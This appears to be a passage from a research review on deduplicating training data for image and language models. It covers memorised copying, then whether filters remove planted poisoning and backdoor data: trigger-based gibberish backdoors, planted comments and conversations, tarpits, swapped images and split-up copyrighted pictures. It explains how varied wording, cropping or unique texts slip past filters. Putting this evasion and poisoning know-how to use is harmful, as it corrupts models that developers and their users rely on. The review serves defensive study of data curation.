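Ninety-four of the recovered images met a strict limit on pixel differences, and checking by eye raised the total to 109, about one for every 3,200 captions. Of these, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person. The one-in-3,200 rate is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users get copies, because choosing captions of heavily duplicated images raised it and counting only near-identical pictures lowered it.

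Most of the recovered images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, but the search started with duplicated images, so it was bound to find mostly those. Webster and colleagues tested only 100 of the most duplicated images in LAION-2B, generating nine pictures for each. They found several more copies, including a photograph of the actor Sylvester Stallone that the model produced whatever noise it started from. But the model did not copy some other heavily duplicated images, so repetition alone does not determine what it memorises.

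Some models also copy images that occur only once in their training data. Nasr and colleagues tested Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on its 500 most unusual training images and recovered three, none of which had duplicates. The same approach recovered none of Stable Diffusion's 10,000 most unusual training images. The researchers attribute the difference to Imagen's larger size, longer training and smaller dataset. Imagen also reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images.

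### Stable Diffusion before and after deduplication

Because the developers of Stable Diffusion deduplicated the training data for version 2, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) could compare versions 1.4 and 2.1 in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*. They took 8 million consecutive entries from LAION-2B, where images from similar websites tend to be listed together. They linked every pair with an SSCD similarity above 0.7 and kept clusters of at least 250 images. This left about 50 clusters totalling some 45,000 images.

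They then gave each model 40 captions from every cluster. Version 1.4 closely copied the images in some clusters, while version 2.1 copied almost none.

Version 2.1 still copied other images. Somepalli and colleagues generated pictures from 100,000 prompts from real users and compared them with about 400 million training images. Around 1,200 of the pictures, or 1.2%, had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to a training image. Earlier work had found that pictures above this level were likely to reproduce at least part of the training image.

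This rate is much higher than one in 3,200, mainly because it includes partial copies. It also includes some false matches between plain textures. But the search covered only about 40% of the dataset, so it will have missed copies of images in the rest.

The two versions also differ in other ways, such as the network that processes the prompt, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from deduplication. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, reports a better-controlled test of two models with the architecture of version 2.1. The developers removed exact duplicates from the training data of both models, and near-duplicates with an SSCD similarity above 0.5 from the data of only one. In the test devised by Nasr and colleagues, the model trained without these near-duplicates produced a fifth as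 many probable copies as the other.

Deduplication helped much less in an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny pictures. Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates and trained a new model. Among about a million generated pictures, it reproduced 986 different training images, 23% fewer than the 1,280 reproduced without deduplication. In such a small dataset, a model trains on every picture many times, so removing duplicates does little to reduce repetition. They expected a larger effect in datasets as big as Stable Diffusion's, and the later test supports this.

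### Template images

Many of the copies that survive deduplication come from templates. A furniture shop may photograph a sofa once and then digitally insert hundreds of different carpets. The pictures are different files, and their perceptual hashes may also differ widely if the carpet fills much of the frame. Deduplication may therefore keep 500 pictures of the same sofa, and the model will train on that sofa 500 times.

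Webster found these copies with a faster method than generating hundreds of pictures per caption. When Stable Diffusion has memorised an image, its caption often produces a clear picture after a single step of noise removal, whereas other captions produce only a blur. Webster used this difference to screen the captions of the 2 million most duplicated images in LAION-2B, then checked the most promising ones against the dataset.

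The table separates three kinds of copy. An exact copy matches the training image that the caption came from. A retrieved copy matches a different training image. A template copy matches a training image except in one area, such as the carpet.

| Model | Deduplicated training data | Exact copies | Retrieved copies | Template copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
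| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney 4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Webster tried far fewer captions on the last two models, so their totals are not comparable with the others. The share of copies that were template copies is more informative. It was 29% for Stable Diffusion 1, 84% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 88% for DeepFloyd IF.

According to Webster, the developers of Stable Diffusion 2 had used a perceptual hash. This is consistent with the results, because a perceptual hash catches resized and recompressed copies but can miss pictures in which a large area has changed. Webster also found that most images behind template copies had relatively few whole-image duplicates, but a great many pictures matched them outside the area that varied.

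Yarkoni and colleagues trace many templates to print-on-demand shops, whose software places any design on a stock photograph of a T-shirt, shower curtain or phone case. Many websites then display the resulting images. The researchers found that many variants of the same photograph were missing from existing lists of duplicates in LAION.

These templates can make a model copy without the user intending it. Yarkoni and colleagues collected 108 product phrases from shopping sites, added simple descriptions such as "floral" or "blue", and gave the prompts to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of these phrases, 43 produced at least one recognisable template, and the team identified 67 templates in total. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" produced the face of a real person who had modelled for a shop.

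The model sometimes combined several sources, for example by giving a person a tattoo from one photograph and hair from another. Such a picture may not be very similar to any single training image, so tests that compare whole pictures can miss the copying. *TACO* (2026) distinguishes this local memorisation, which affects part of a picture, from global memorisation, which reproduces a training image's whole layout.

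A looser threshold would catch more templates, as Webster suggests, but it would also delete more pictures like the two bar charts. The articles about French communes present the same trade-off. Comparing parts of pictures could reveal the repetition, but it requires many more comparisons, and the developer would still have to decide which variants to keep.

### Repeated captions

Copying also depends on the captions. Among the clusters that Somepalli and colleagues had found, Stable Diffusion 1.4 closely copied only those whose captions were also similar. Webster found the same pattern in a larger set of images. The images that the model reproduced exactly shared a caption with their duplicates far more often than other heavily duplicated images did.

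To separate the effects of images and captions, Somepalli and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on small datasets in which they repeated some images. The copies of an image either all had the same caption or had different ones, taken from 20 that a captioning model wrote for that image. They measured copying by the SSCD similarity between each generated picture and its closest training image, and reported the 95th percentile.

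When the captions were the same, more repetition generally led to more copying. When they varied, more repetition slightly reduced copying but also made the generated pictures somewhat worse. One explanation is that a caption can lead the model to reproduce a stored picture. If an image always has the same caption, the model can learn a strong link between the two, but 20 different captions spread that link across many prompts.

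Copying also depends on how specific the captions are. Somepalli and colleagues trained models on the same set of images with different types of caption. Copying was lowest when every image had the caption "An image" and highest when each had its own accurate description. Strings of random words, unique to each image, led to less copying than accurate descriptions, so a unique caption seems to help a model reproduce a training image most when it also describes that image.

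In *FPAN*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) reduced copying without removing any images. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 images and added random noise to the embeddings of the caption tokens. When each token had a 50% chance of receiving noise, the copying score fell from 0.615 to 0.477, and a standard measure of picture quality hardly changed.

These experiments probably exaggerate the effect of captions in ordinary training, because the datasets were so small. In the tests with 10,000 images, Somepalli and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps with 16 images per step, so the model trained on each image about 160 times on average. But the results help to explain how a model can still copy an image after deduplication. The one remaining copy may have a very distinctive caption, which the model can learn to associate with that image.

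Developers now often replace web captions with descriptions written by other models. To help image generators follow prompts, Aubin and colleagues captioned their dataset with four models, whose outputs ranged from short labels to long descriptions. Such captions might reduce copying if a generator trains on different captions for the same picture, or increase it if the long descriptions are more distinctive.

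### Duplicates that the search misses

As with text, whether an altered copy survives also depends on the developer's threshold. Two pictures with an SSCD similarity of 0.6 would have counted as duplicates in the Stable Diffusion 3 test, where the threshold was 0.5, but not in the dataset that Aubin and colleagues built.

Some copies remain after deduplication because the program never compares them. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 divided their images into 16,000 clusters by SSCD embedding and searched for duplicates only within each cluster. If the clusters are equal in size, this cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of 16,000. But the program cannot match a picture and its copy at any threshold if they fall into different clusters. This is most likely to happen with heavily altered copies, because their embeddings are further from those of the original pictures.

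Remaining duplicates can lead to copying even if the model otherwise generates new pictures. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) describes an experiment that duplicated only part of CIFAR-10. The generated pictures fell into two groups, one very close to the duplicated images and the other not close to any training image. An average similarity score would hide the first group if it were small, which is why Somepalli and colleagues looked at the top 5% of scores.

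### Newer image and video models

Developers of recent models still use similar filters. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), the report on an image generator, describes an SSCD search within 16,000 clusters that removed about 20% of the candidate images. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes how Nvidia compared embeddings of whole clips and removed about 30% of the training data for its Cosmos video models. Nvidia kept the highest-resolution version of each clip. Both teams said they did this partly to reduce memorisation, but the share of data removed does not show how much less a model copies.

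Cutting long recordings into short clips for video datasets can produce near-duplicates, because neighbouring clips can look almost the same. *xGen-VideoSyn-1* (2024) describes a filter that compares clips by their CLIP embeddings and deletes the shorter of any two with a similarity above 0.9.

Copying seems weaker in newer image models, but it has not stopped. Yarkoni and colleagues took the product phrases that had made Stable Diffusion 1.4 copy product photographs and tried them on three models released in 2024: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 schnell and Midjourney 6.1. All three still produced some pictures that resembled the original photographs, though less often or less exactly. In some pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, only a person's distinctive pose remained. The researchers had chosen the phrases for an older model, so they may have missed templates that only the newer ones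 had memorised. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) uses 10 images that Midjourney 6 appears to have memorised, many of them of celebrities.

Image generators other than diffusion models can also copy training images. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) reports tests on models that represent a picture as a series of tokens and predict them, as a language model predicts text. The researchers supplied the first tokens of a training image and let the model generate the rest, the image equivalent of prefix completion. They recovered near-identical training images from three such models, using far less computation than Nasr and colleagues had needed for diffusion models. Two of the models had memorised the same five images, so some pictures may be easier to memorise regardless of architecture.

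Video generators also copy their training data. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) reports copying in all four text-to-video models tested on clips from WebVid-10M, a public dataset in their training data. One of them, ModelScope, is built on Stable Diffusion and also reproduced still images from that model's training data.

A fine-tuned model can copy images that the original model memorised. Webster found that two image generators, which other developers had made by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1, produced 73 and 90 exact copies of images from LAION-2B. Deduplicating only the fine-tuning data would not have prevented these copies, because Stable Diffusion 1 had already memorised the images.

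## Whether text deduplication removes planted documents

Deduplication works well against planted text that repeats. If an adversary publishes the same document on 250 websites, a keep-one filter reduces the copies to one, and a delete-all filter removes them all. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* compares documents across the whole data mixture as well as within each source, so it would also match copies spread over different kinds of site.

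Some pipelines would keep more than one copy of a planted document. Deduplicating each web crawl separately can leave one copy per crawl. *UltraData-Code* keeps half of the files in a cluster, which would leave 125 of 250 planted files. Its preference for popular repositories would not help if the adversary planted every file in the cluster.

Exact filters can also miss copies that look identical to a reader. Idahl and colleagues hashed each page's text exactly as their extraction program produced it, so one extra space would make a copy count as new. Such differences occur by accident in real data. *CMASS* (2026), which describes a set of search tests built on the web dataset ClimbMix, lists the dataset's 20 largest groups of exact duplicates, two of which contain the same visible text and differ by a single byte of white space.

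Planted documents that teach a behaviour can vary in wording, and in some of the best-known poisoning experiments they shared almost no text.

### 250 documents with almost nothing in common

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether poisoning a larger model takes more planted documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

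The planted documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger and to write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues had each model continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

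The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the largest, so the number of planted documents mattered much more than their share. If a filter halves a dataset but misses every planted document, their share doubles, but these results suggest that this would make little difference. Removing 150 of the 250 documents, however, would have left 100, which was too few for the attack to work. According to a summary by Anthropic, which took part in the study, the two largest models began to respond to the trigger after training on roughly 100 to 125 planted documents.

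A near-duplicate filter would probably not have removed any of the planted documents. Each began with a passage of varying length from an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens, so the documents shared only the trigger. If the filter compares five-word shingles, a one-word trigger produces no shared shingles, because every shingle that contains it also contains four neighbouring words, which differ between documents. The Jaccard similarity of two planted documents is therefore close to zero, far below any threshold a developer could use.

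A filter might instead match a planted document to the ordinary text its opening was copied from, if that text is also in the dataset. A filter that removes repeated strings could then delete the copied opening but leave the trigger and the gibberish. The RealNews filter, which compared only the first 100 characters of each article, would treat most planted documents as duplicates of their sources and could remove either version.

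Deduplication would also be unreliable against the English-to-German backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested. Each planted text was an ordinary 2,048-token document with about 300 tokens translated into German. If the original were also in the dataset, the two versions would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.74, and FineWeb's filter would have roughly a 74% chance of matching them. Even then, the filter keeps one version at random, so the planted one would remain about half the time.

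Souly and colleagues did not test whether deduplication removes planted documents. They put the documents straight into the training data and describe no filter that the documents had to pass first. Some of their language-switching tests used a model trained on deduplicated data, but they added the planted text afterwards. The experiments therefore measure the effects planted documents can have once they are in a training set, and Souly and colleagues leave data filtering to future work.

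Anthropic warns that the threshold of 250 documents may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also points out that an attacker who was sure of getting one page into the training data could make that page longer. A filter that compares whole documents would miss any repetition within the page, but one that removes repeated passages inside documents, like the one used for Olmo 3, might catch some of it.

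### Planted conversations and further training

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from planted conversations. They tested four attacks separately. Three used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour one product over another or state a false comparison, such as that California is larger than Texas.

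After the researchers trained the models further to act as helpful and safe assistants, all the attacks except the one involving harmful requests still had a measurable effect. The gibberish attack persisted even when planted text made up only 0.001% of the data. Souly and colleagues report that their backdoors did not survive further training, so it is unclear how often such attacks would affect a finished chatbot.

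Zhang and colleagues did not test whether filters would remove their planted conversations. They expect the ones that repeat prompts or compare products to pass most filters, because these conversations are in ordinary English. They think a toxicity filter might catch some of the harmful answers, and a perplexity filter might catch the gibberish.

Deduplication would probably affect the four attacks differently. Every gibberish answer was a different random string, so these conversations had little in common beyond the trigger and the speaker labels. The comparisons were probably much more repetitive. They covered 100 pairs of products or facts with 40 training questions each, or 4,000 in total, but 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, or at least 25,000 tokens per question. Unless the researchers used very many different answers, the same conversations must have occurred many times,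 and an exact-duplicate filter would have removed most of them.

An attack that works on an unfiltered dataset may therefore fail on a deduplicated one, unless the adversary varies the text. This takes little effort now that language models can write thousands of versions of the same conversation.

### Short passages on different pages

An adversary can also plant text on other people's websites, for example by posting comments. Whole-document filters miss such passages even if every comment is identical.

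Suppose two 1,000-word pages share only one 38-word comment. Each page has 996 five-word shingles, 34 of them from the comment. The pages share 34 of 1,958 distinct shingles, so their Jaccard similarity is about 0.02. With FineWeb's settings, the chance that the filter would match them is less than one in a trillion. The shared passage would have to be about 860 words long to raise the similarity to 0.75. Posting the comment on thousands more pages would not help the filter find it, because each pair's similarity would stay the same.

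Graf and colleagues developed HalfLife, a method for estimating how often planted comments would reach a training set. It multiplies a comment's chances of getting through each of three stages.

| Stage | What Graf and colleagues measured | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Posting | Common Crawl pages with a comment system | 3.4% |
| Text extraction | Planted comments still present in the extracted text | 71.9% |
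| Filtering | Pages that passed rules on format, language and quality | 5.5% |
| All three | Pages that would carry a planted comment into the training set | 0.13% |

The paper measured the first of its three stages on 181,857 pages from a crawl in late 2025. To avoid harming real websites, it then replaced existing comments in stored copies of the pages with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. The filters came from the pipeline for Dolma 3, the training data for Olmo 3. The introduction gives the overall figure as 0.15%, but multiplying the figures for the three stages gives 0.13%.

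That estimate would be lower for an adversary who did not want to register on each site. In a separate count of about 373,000 pages with comment systems, only 23% accepted comments without an account. The estimate also depends on the pipeline, since other developers use different extraction programs and quality filters.

Graf and colleagues also applied a document-level deduplication filter, and it did not change how many pages survived. The similarity calculation predicts this result, but the test is weak evidence because the paper names the program, Duplodocus, without giving its similarity threshold or explaining which documents it compared. If Duplodocus compared only the roughly 6,200 sampled pages that had comments, it would have missed any copies of those pages outside the sample.

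At a success rate of 0.13%, an adversary would have to try about 190,000 pages to get a comment into 250 training documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, and they chose 250 because it was enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. But the planted documents in those experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas a 37.5-word comment has about 50. The 250 comments would contain about 12,500 tokens in total, compared with 420,000 in the original experiment, so 250 may be far too few.

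To test whether comments can influence a model, Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with planted comparisons between rival companies. When planted text made up 0.01% of the tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.2% of test questions, compared with 52.5% for a model trained without it. Further training to follow instructions removed most of the effect, bringing the figures to 54.6% and 51.3%.

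These models trained on heavily repeated text. The researchers used only 40 planted questions and answers for each pair of companies. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so each planted text would have occurred about 260 times at the lowest rate tested, 0.001%, and about 26,000 times at the highest, 0.1%. The experiment therefore shows what happens when nobody removes repeated passages.

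A filter that works on passages could remove many of these repeats. The planted comments averaged about 50 tokens, so Lee and colleagues' 50-token string filter would find only the longer ones. Dolma's paragraph filter would find identical comments of any length if the extraction program put each comment in its own paragraph. But changing a few words in each comment would be enough to evade both filters.

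Graf and colleagues note that an adversary could use a language model to write many differently worded comments. They had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this did not make the comments significantly more likely to survive filtering. Rewording may therefore help a comment escape a search for repeated passages without helping it pass the quality filters, which remove most pages with comments.

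Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in better prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this method, claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of rewritten documents, whereas random gibberish survived in 1.2%. Rewriting may also turn identical comments into differently worded ones, so a developer who wants to find repeated planted text should look for it before rewriting.

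### Tarpits and poisoned code

*Anti-AI in the Wild* examines tools that people have deployed. Some are tarpits, or crawler traps, such as Nepenthes. Another, Poison Fountain, supplies text and code with deliberate errors, which website owners can serve to crawlers in place of their own pages. The researchers collected web addresses that Reddit users said served such material, then searched for them in six Common Crawl snapshots from January to June 2026. Three of the eight addresses they checked had such pages in the archive.

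| Source | Pages captured | Distinct documents | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Nepenthes | 511 | 495 | 16 |
| Tarpit on a blogger's website | 179 | 55 | 124 |

The blogger's tarpit reuses a small pool of pages at many addresses, and one page appeared at 13 of them. Exact deduplication would therefore remove 69% of the captures from that tarpit. Nepenthes generates separate text for each address, and Poison Fountain generates a new response to every request, so exact deduplication would remove only 16 of their combined 525 captures.

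When the researchers ran the blogger's 55 distinct pages through a reconstruction of FineWeb's pipeline, 38 survived. Near-duplicate removal was the only step that removed any, as every page passed the rules on format and quality. Exact and near-duplicate removal together would therefore reduce the 179 captured pages to 38.

Only 3.0% of the archived pages from the Nepenthes tarpit survived the FineWeb pipeline, mainly because of a quality filter rather than deduplication. That filter checks a page's format, not whether its text makes sense, and the researchers found that changes to punctuation and layout could greatly alter how many tarpit pages it removed.

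Poison Fountain's code was much harder to filter. The researchers collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026, of which 98% were unique. They checked 164 code files by hand and found that 66.5% contained errors, such as faulty logic or calls to functions that do not exist. They then ran the code through the pipeline for the StarCoder2 family of coding models. The pipeline, which includes near-duplicate removal, kept 93.6% of the poisoned files and 95.0% of a sample of real files from GitHub. Of the kept poisoned files that were checked, 65.2% had errors, almost the same share as before filtering.

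This comparison assumes that someone uploads the poisoned code to a public repository, because StarCoder2's developers collected code from repositories rather than web pages. It is also weak evidence of how near-duplicate removal would affect real and poisoned code in a full dataset, because the real files were a sample of 2,000 from 104 repositories, and most of their copies elsewhere on GitHub would have been missing. In *UltraData-Code*, near-duplicate removal and the deletion of some unwanted data files together cut a much larger collection by 44%. Newly generated code has no older copies, so such a filter could remove a large share of the real files and hardly any of the poisoned ones.

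A filter for repeated strings would find the ordinary parts of the poisoned files and leave the errors in place. Every error that the researchers confirmed by hand in *Anti-AI in the Wild* occurred only once in the 2,000 responses. The passages that recurred were harmless, such as licence notices and the names of real functions.

The researchers also tested three published sets of poisoned data that other teams had used to change models' behaviour. One contained film reviews with a backdoor, and the others targeted code completion and chat models. They ran each set and a clean version of it through the same filters, and the survival rates of the two versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. In the chat data, the poisoned version sometimes survived at a higher rate than the clean one because it contained fluent answers where the clean version had brief refusals.

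These results limit the more optimistic view in *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* (Das et al., 2024), which lists data curation, usually including near-duplicate removal, among the defences that can mitigate basic poisoning attacks. This is reasonable when an adversary inserts many copies of one text or makes only small changes to a template. But the survey also describes more advanced attacks, including TrojanPuzzle, which hides the suspicious parts of planted code. The later tests used TrojanPuzzle as their code-completion attack, and full curation pipelines removed at most 3.3 percentage points more of its poisoned files than of the clean ones.

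### Clusters of duplicates as a warning sign

A cluster of duplicates may reveal an attack even if the filter leaves one planted copy in the training set. For example, the same product claim on hundreds of unrelated websites would be worth investigating. But most pipelines delete the extra copies without recording where they came from, so the developer cannot later tell whether a document appeared on one website or hundreds.

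For each distinct text in their German academic dataset, Idahl and colleagues recorded the addresses where it had appeared, how often the crawler had captured it and when. They also linked different versions of a page at the same address. A developer could use these records to find texts that suddenly appeared on many sites, or old pages to which someone had recently added a passage. Graf and colleagues suggest a similar check that would compare successive captures of a page and treat newly added comments as a higher risk.

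The records would also be useful after training. Anthropic notes that an attacker has to choose the planted text before the developer inspects the data. If someone finds suspicious behaviour in the finished model, a developer with a full list of copies can look for its source.

Cluster size alone is a poor guide to whether documents were planted. According to *CMASS*, the largest groups of exact duplicates in ClimbMix consist overwhelmingly of website boilerplate and pages whose main text the extraction program failed to capture. The largest group came from an empty box on a research portal. A group of 250 planted documents would be far smaller than the largest near-duplicate clusters in C4, so a developer who inspected only the largest clusters would miss it.

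Document length may help narrow the search for planted documents. In ClimbMix, 19.68% of documents shorter than 32 tokens had an exact duplicate, compared with 0.32% of those longer than 16,384 tokens. A cluster of long duplicates is therefore much more unusual than a cluster of short ones, although it may just be several copies of a public-domain book.

Developers who weight documents by cluster size could help an adversary. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of Portuguese web pages, keeps one document from each near-duplicate cluster but gives documents from larger clusters more weight, on the assumption that widely copied pages are more valuable. If a developer uses these weights to decide how often to repeat each document in training, a planted document with many copies will regain some of the repetition that deduplication removed. The dataset limits the weights of very large clusters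 because these often contain spam or boilerplate, but a moderately large planted cluster could stay below the limit.

Counting websites instead of pages in each cluster would reduce this risk when one site serves the same text at many addresses, as the blogger's tarpit does. It would not help against an adversary who controls many sites or posts on other people's sites.

Clustering whole documents also does not reveal a comment that appears on hundreds of otherwise different pages. A developer would have to count repeated passages instead, and the comment would be hard to pick out among repeated menus, licences and quotations. If every planted document is different, as in the gibberish experiments, neither method would find a cluster.

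*Anti-AI in the Wild* could not trace Poison Fountain's output across the web by searching for its errors, because none of them recurred. The paper also tested comparing the names of functions and other code elements with a list taken from real code, but this wrongly flagged 61.5% of genuine names as invented. It relied instead on Common Crawl's records of which pages had come from addresses known to serve poisoned material.

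They recommend that developers watch for public posts that disclose such addresses, since these can identify a source however much its text varies. But this works only for disclosed sources. None of the Reddit posts in the study mentioned two websites run by the developer of Iocaine, another tarpit, yet Common Crawl had stored 4,353 distinct documents of tarpit output from them, almost eight times as many as from the three disclosed addresses.

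## Planted images and image duplicate filters

Many researchers have planted images in training data to change how a model behaves, but few have checked whether a duplicate filter would remove them. In one of the most direct tests, *PoisonedEncoder*, Liu, Jia and Gong (2022) poisoned the training data of an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into embeddings.

### Poisoning an image encoder

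The encoder learned by contrastive pretraining, which needs no labels. As in SSCD's training, it learned to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same picture. Random cropping was the alteration that mattered here. Other developers can then use the encoder to build classifiers for their own tasks from fairly few labelled pictures.

The attacker made each planted image by joining two pictures. One was the target, such as a stop sign, which the attacker wanted classifiers to get wrong. The other came from the class the attacker wanted them to choose instead, such as speed limit signs. One random crop of the image could show mostly the target and another mostly the second picture, so the encoder learned to give the two pictures similar embeddings. Classifiers built on the encoder then tended to confuse them.

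Liu and colleagues planted 500 images in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and 1,000 in Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000. They ran each experiment ten times and tested classifiers for three tasks. Depending on the dataset and task, the classifier gave the target the attacker's label in 40% to 100% of runs. The attack succeeded in 70% of runs on the full ImageNet dataset, where they tested only one task.

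Some of the planted images were exact duplicates. The attacker had 50 pictures from the chosen class and four ways of arranging each one with the target, which makes 200 combinations. In 500 random draws, about 184 of these would occur at least once, so a filter that keeps one copy of each image would leave about that many of the 500 planted images. An attacker with thousands of pictures would create hardly any duplicates.

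Liu and colleagues therefore added a second filter after duplicate removal. It sorted the remaining images into 100 clusters by pixel values and deleted the four whose images were most alike, one for each arrangement. This stopped the attack when the planted images contained whole source pictures, because images with the same arrangement had the same target in the same place.

When the attacker cropped both pictures at random before joining them, the filter missed nearly all the planted images. Cropping shifts and enlarges a picture's contents, so pixels in the same position no longer match. The attack still had a high success rate when the crops were 0.8 times the size of the originals. Smaller crops weakened the attack even without a filter, since the encoder had less chance to learn the link between the complete pictures.

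SSCD might find some of these images because it tolerates cropping far better than pixel comparison does, but Liu and colleagues did not test it.

They also built a backdoor version of the attack, which made classifiers give the attacker's label to 97% of test pictures containing the trigger. Each planted image combined one of 500 pictures containing the trigger with one of 50 aeroplane pictures. With at least 25,000 possible pairs, few would repeat, so an exact filter would remove only about five of the 500 planted images. But each aeroplane picture would appear in about ten planted images, so a detector that recognises pasted pictures might find more.

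*Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) reports a test of exact duplicate removal on a database of images and text that a model searches when it answers questions, rather than on a training set. Because every planted image was different in one version of the attack, deleting files with matching hashes had no effect, and the attack succeeded on 94% of questions in one test set both before and after. An exact filter would fail on a training set for the same reason.

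### Images swapped at expired web addresses

LAION-400M and similar datasets list web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. If a domain lapses after the list is published, anyone who buys it can serve a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that this would cost little, and also tested how such swaps affect a model.

Researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a CLIP model on the whole dataset. Someone who buys lapsed domains can replace the images hosted there but not the captions stored in the dataset, so the researchers chose images whose existing captions suited the attack. In 60% of cases, the model gave the target picture the wrong label the researchers had chosen. A second attack, meant to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a particular picture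 as unsafe, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

This is much stronger evidence about large training sets than an experiment on CIFAR-10, but Carlini and colleagues did not test whether deduplication would have removed the swapped images. That would depend partly on when the developer looked for duplicates. A search by the dataset's creators before they publish the list cannot find pictures that someone swaps in later. Webster and colleagues' search of LAION-2B would also have missed them, because it used embeddings of the pictures that the creators originally downloaded.

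A developer who searches for duplicates after downloading the images could catch an attacker who serves the same picture at all 1,000 addresses. The search might find nothing if the attacker serves 1,000 different pictures.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none. In CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, they found one domain whose new owner answered every image request with an advertisement. If the advertisement was always the same file, an exact-duplicate filter would keep only one copy. In LAION-400M, 183 million images had changed by August 2022, judging by their CLIP embeddings, which is too many for a developer to check by hand.

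### File hashes as an integrity check

Dataset creators can prevent these swaps by publishing a SHA-256 hash of each original file. The download program hashes each file it receives and rejects any whose hash does not match. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC3M, published such hashes. The team also added the check as an option in the most popular download program.

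The hash check detects every swap, but it also rejects images that a website has re-encoded, resized or cropped for ordinary reasons. Of the original CC3M images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who enforced the check would lose 62% of the images still available.

A perceptual hash would still match after many of these harmless changes, and COYO-700M, another large image dataset, includes one for each image. Carlini and colleagues argue that checking these hashes would not stop an attack, because the attacker could adjust a planted picture until its perceptual hash matched the original's.

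An integrity check and an exact-duplicate filter can use the same hash function, but the integrity check compares a file with the one that the dataset's creators downloaded from the same address, while the duplicate filter compares it with the other files in the dataset. If a planted picture was already at 1,000 addresses when the creators listed them, all 1,000 copies would pass the integrity check, but the duplicate filter would find them. A single picture swapped in later would fail the integrity check but pass the duplicate filter if it resembled nothing else in the dataset.

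Even a filter that catches most planted images may not prevent an attack. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports a much smaller experiment, also on CLIP. Targeted attacks still succeeded about 54% of the time after 75% or 85% of the planted image-caption pairs were discarded before pretraining.

### A protected picture in pieces

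Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, so a few planted images can make up a much larger share of the data. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, used fine-tuning to make Stable Diffusion reproduce a copyrighted image that was not in the fine-tuning data. They imagined an attacker who owns the copyright and wants grounds to sue the model's developer.

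They divided the protected picture into about five elements, such as a cartoon character's eyes or tail. Each planted image showed one element in an otherwise new scene, and its caption included a phrase describing that element. The model learned to associate each phrase with its element, so a prompt containing all the phrases could make it reassemble the elements.

A filter that compares whole images with the protected picture finds few planted images, because most of each planted image is new. For pictures of Pokémon characters, the closest planted image had an average SSCD similarity of 0.44 to the protected picture, while the closest ordinary image in the dataset was more similar, at 0.49. Wang and colleagues counted an image as a copy only if its similarity was above 0.5.

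The closest planted image ranked about 18th on average, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also have removed about 17 other images. The similarity scores were low partly because the researchers replaced any planted image that SSCD rated as too similar to the original.

In the main experiments, planted images made up 5%, 10% or 15% of the fine-tuning data. When the protected pictures came from the image generator Midjourney, 17%, 48% and 55% of the images generated from the trigger prompt were copies, respectively. For the Pokémon pictures, the rates were 9%, 33% and 37%. The table shows the Midjourney results with more ordinary images or fewer planted ones.

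| Planted images (average) | Ordinary images | Generated images that copied the protected picture |
|---|---|---|
| 118 | 5,000 | 25.17% |
| 118 | 10,000 | 15.67% |
| 118 | 30,000 | 4.62% |
| 118 | 60,000 | 1.13% |
| 59 | 10,000 | 6.87% |
| 36 | 10,000 | 3.73% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0% |

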